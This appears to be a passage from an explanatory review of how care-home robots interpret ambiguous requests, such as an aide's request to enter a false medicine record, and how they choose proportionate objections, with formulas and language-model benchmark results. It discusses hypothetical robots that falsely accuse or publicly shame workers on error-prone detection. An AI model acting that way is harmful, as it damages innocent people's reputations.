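Before it applies such rules, the robot needs to know what the aide is asking for. The algorithm that Jackson and Williams developed takes every plausible meaning of an ambiguous request and tries it out in a temporary copy of what the robot knows about the world. It rules out any meaning that would require a forbidden action, lead to a forbidden state or be impossible to carry out. The reply depends on how many meanings are left:

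- If none is left, the robot explains what is wrong with each.
- If one is left, the robot says that it assumes this is what the person meant, and begins.
- If several are left, the robot asks the person to choose among those only.

In a simulated test, the room held a plastic vase and a fragile one that the robot was not allowed to fetch. When told to get "the vase", the robot said it would get the plastic one and explained why it couldn't get the other. When told to destroy "the notebook" when there were two, it said it couldn't destroy either.

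Suppose the aide's request could mean the ground-floor round or the rounds on both floors, but only the ground-floor round took place. The robot would record that round and explain why it couldn't record the upstairs one. The aide would learn that the false entry was forbidden, without being accused of wanting something she may never have wanted.

This generous assumption can be wrong. If the robot can't see the object someone means, it may act confidently on the wrong one. Jackson also questions whether the assumption makes sense when dozens of meanings are forbidden and only one is innocent. A request as vague as "Take the thing to the place" could have thousands of meanings, too many to simulate or to list in a reply.

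### Blame that nobody intended

A robot can sound accusing even when its reasoning doesn't accuse anyone. In *Blame, What is it Good For?*, Briggs imagines a delivery robot called Postie that needs a colleague, Bob, to take a parcel across the site. Postie could tell Bob to deliver the parcel, ask whether he can, or hint by saying, "This package has not been delivered to Building 23 yet." When Gupta and colleagues had people rate requests like these, they rated hints ruder than direct orders, even though a hint should be the most polite option because it leaves the listener the most freedom to do nothing. The researchers noted that such a hint can sound like a complaint.

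The care-home robot might say "The upstairs round has no entry yet" only as a reminder, but an aide on duty upstairs could easily take it to mean that she has failed at her job. To prevent this, the robot would have to apply the path model to its own sentence before speaking, and check whether a listener could infer that somebody broke a norm and who it was. Briggs also cites early evidence that people think less of a robot the more it blames them for a failed task.

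Briggs also objects to programs that express blame as a single number. If a parcel that Bob was meant to deliver never arrives, he may have stolen it, forgotten it, found the office locked, left it with someone who has a similar name, or delivered it correctly before somebody else took it. Theft deserves a lot of blame and correct delivery none, but the cases in between may get similar scores although they call for different responses. An aide who forgot the medicine round may need a reminder next time, while one who had no key to the cupboard needs a key. If a robot had only a score of "3 out of 10" for each, it would speak to them in the same way.

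### Calculating a proportionate reply

Wen and Williams offer a deliberately simple formula for choosing among possible replies. It adds the moral benefit of a reply to its social benefit, which is always zero or negative:

U_A = U_MA + U_SA

U_MA = Σ ( |S_a − S_i| − |S_a − S_c| − β|S_a − S_c| )

U_SA = −Σ ( I(O_i, v) × F(v, A) )

The symbols have these meanings:

- A is a possible reply, U_A is its total utility, and U_MA and U_SA are its moral and social utility.
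- v is the violator and O_i is observer number i. Each sum (Σ) covers all the observers, including the violator.
- S_a is how severe the violation actually is, S_i is how severe observer i thinks it is, and S_c is how severe the reply makes it sound.
- β is the weight of an extra penalty for misrepresenting the severity. Wen and Williams suggest that it might be higher for a robot teacher than for a robot tour guide.
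- I(O_i, v) is how much the violator cares about her image in front of observer i.
- F(v, A) is how much the reply threatens her face.

In an example with invented numbers, the false entry has a severity of 8 out of 10. The aide thinks it is 3, and a trainee who overhears thinks it is 5. β is 0.5, and I is 0.5 for both the aide and the trainee.

| Reply | S_c | F | U_MA | U_SA | U_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
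| Question: "Are you sure I should enter that?" | 4 | 1 | −4 | −1 | −5 |
| Correction: "The record is only for medicines that residents have actually taken." | 6 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Rebuke: "You are asking me to falsify a record." | 8 | 6 | 8 | −6 | 2 |

The correction, for instance, reduces the aide's error from 5 to 2 and the trainee's from 3 to 2, a gain of 4. It understates the severity by 2, which subtracts 0.5 × 2 for each listener and leaves a moral utility of 2. The face threat subtracts another 0.5 × 2 for each listener, which brings the correction's total to 0, while the rebuke has the highest total.

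If the aide's manager takes the trainee's place, the manager also puts the severity at 5, but the manager's opinion matters three times as much to the aide (I = 1.5). The totals become −6 for the question, −2 for the correction and −4 for the rebuke, so the correction is best. If β were above 1, the rebuke would be best again. A designer who sets β therefore decides how readily the robot will humiliate someone for the sake of accuracy.

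Under the formula, the listeners' prior beliefs don't affect which reply scores highest, because |S_a − S_i| is the same for every reply. They could affect only whether the robot speaks at all. With the manager present, every reply scores below zero, so a robot that scored silence at zero would say nothing, even though the manager might take its silence for approval. The formula assumes that listeners will accept whatever severity the robot conveys.

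More seriously, it doesn't represent fault. The aide whose colleague lied to her would get the same rebuke as the aide who skipped the round, because the false entry is equally severe in both cases. The robot would have to go through the path model first and consider rebukes only if it found the aide was to blame.

The robot also needs a value for S_a, and people may not agree on one. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, chose 450 everyday situations that an existing dataset had marked as bad or rude. Their raters found only 73% of them morally wrong. Wen and Williams suggest asking the relevant community what norms it follows. This may work for a rule about medicine records, but the staff might give the robot several answers about a joke that mocks a colleague.

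### When other people are listening

The formula simply adds up the observers, which Wen and Williams admit is too crude. Correcting the violator may matter more than correcting a bystander. Someone else in the room may have done the same thing without knowing it was wrong, and would lose face too. Embarrassment doesn't grow evenly with the audience, since ten more witnesses make a bigger difference when there are already two than when there are already 102.

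The formula leaves out how the victim might react to the rebuke. A resident who missed her medicine might be glad to hear the robot object, or she might feel that it has made her look helpless and taken away her chance to complain for herself.

It also treats all face threat as a cost. Wen and Williams point out that seeing a wrongdoer called out can relieve the people she harmed, and that a harsh reply may be easier to remember. But a robot that counted embarrassment as a benefit might look for opportunities to shame people in public. Wen and Williams would need to limit that benefit, and they don't yet know how large it is.

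According to Briggs and colleagues, status matters as well. An aide loses more face if someone senior is watching, so she may respond better to a mild objection, whereas the trainee might learn more from a strong one. The robot could avoid part of this conflict by refusing briefly in front of everyone and explaining the fault to the aide later, but a formula that scores one sentence at a time can't produce that plan.

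### How often language models get it wrong

Language models can now recognise many norm violations without hand-written rules. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports tests of five models on stories and images in which people kept or broke one of five norms. The best, GPT-4o, was right 98.75% of the time with text and 92.5% with images. However, the tests covered few norms, GPT-4o is now old, and the models did worse on norms about how to treat violators. The paper nevertheless recommends one of the models for building robots that identify and punish violations.

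Even 92.5% accuracy would be far too low to justify a rebuke. Suppose that one request in a hundred is improper, and that the detector is equally accurate for proper and improper requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it would catch about 9 of the 10 improper ones and wrongly flag about 74 of the 990 proper ones, so nearly nine in ten accusations would be false. At 98.75% accuracy, more than half would still be false. A robot should require much stronger evidence for a rebuke than for a question, because a mistaken question takes only a few seconds of the aide's time, while a mistaken rebuke may ruin her reputation.

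A robot at work also has to notice the violation before anyone describes it. *NormAct* (2026) tests this by giving a model an ordinary goal that it can reach either by respecting an unstated norm or by violating it. It concludes that models need to get better at picking out the relevant cues in a scene and using them in their plans, and that more general knowledge of norms is not enough.

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most complete test so far, in which current models controlled a simulated household robot for 750 scored episodes. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 83.5% of all episodes but only 77% of those in which a request affected several people. Across the best models from six providers, the average pass rate was 87.4% for remembering people's preferences and history but 66.1% for working out what each person knew or believed. Scores on beliefs ranged from 26.7% to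 86.7%. The robot must be able to work out what people know or believe to tell the dishonest aide from the one whose colleague lied to her.

The robot's norms came from a list, and it followed them well. When the researchers reversed some of them, for instance so that it should serve children before elders, seven models still passed in 56 of the 57 cases they had passed before. This suggests that a robot could adapt to a home with unusual customs, but also that it would apply a bad norm from the managers about as faithfully as a good one. The episodes involved simulated people and mostly tested helpfulness, so they don't provide an error rate for rebukes.

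Rai and colleagues tested a task closer to choosing a reply. They asked 871 Americans how observers would and should react to the violations in their 450 situations, and put the same questions to six language models released during 2025. People expected family and close friends to do nothing in 22% of cases, and strangers to do nothing in 60%. The models expected too much punishment, especially from people not close to the violator. Their average F1 score for predicting strangers' behaviour was 0.48, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of real cases that a model identifies with the share of its predictions that are right. When asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models chose gossip less often and verbal confrontation more often.

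The human answers are also predictions, and people often overestimate how harshly others will react. If they did so here, the models are further from actual behaviour than the scores indicate. A robot that relied on such a model to decide whether a rebuke was warranted might confront a temporary worker when most people would let the matter pass. Confronting her may still be right when the matter concerns a medicine record, but perhaps not when it is a rude remark in the staff room.

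Briggs and colleagues warned in 2021 against letting a neural network word the robot's reply, because such systems produced plausible text without regard to its accuracy or moral effect. They described an alternative in which the robot produces several sentences and ranks them by criteria such as politeness, weighted to suit the situation. A current language model could easily supply the sentences, and another could check them. *Cultural Compass* (2026) describes such a checker for chatbots. It identifies the norms relevant to a conversation and then looks for violations in the chatbot's reply. If the user is already breaking a norm, the checker faults a reply that encourages the violation but not one that corrects or discourages it.

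Such a checker would catch a robot that agreed to falsify the record. But it might well approve a rebuke to the innocent aide, because it checks whether the robot discourages a false entry. To catch that mistake, it would need information about what her colleague had told her.
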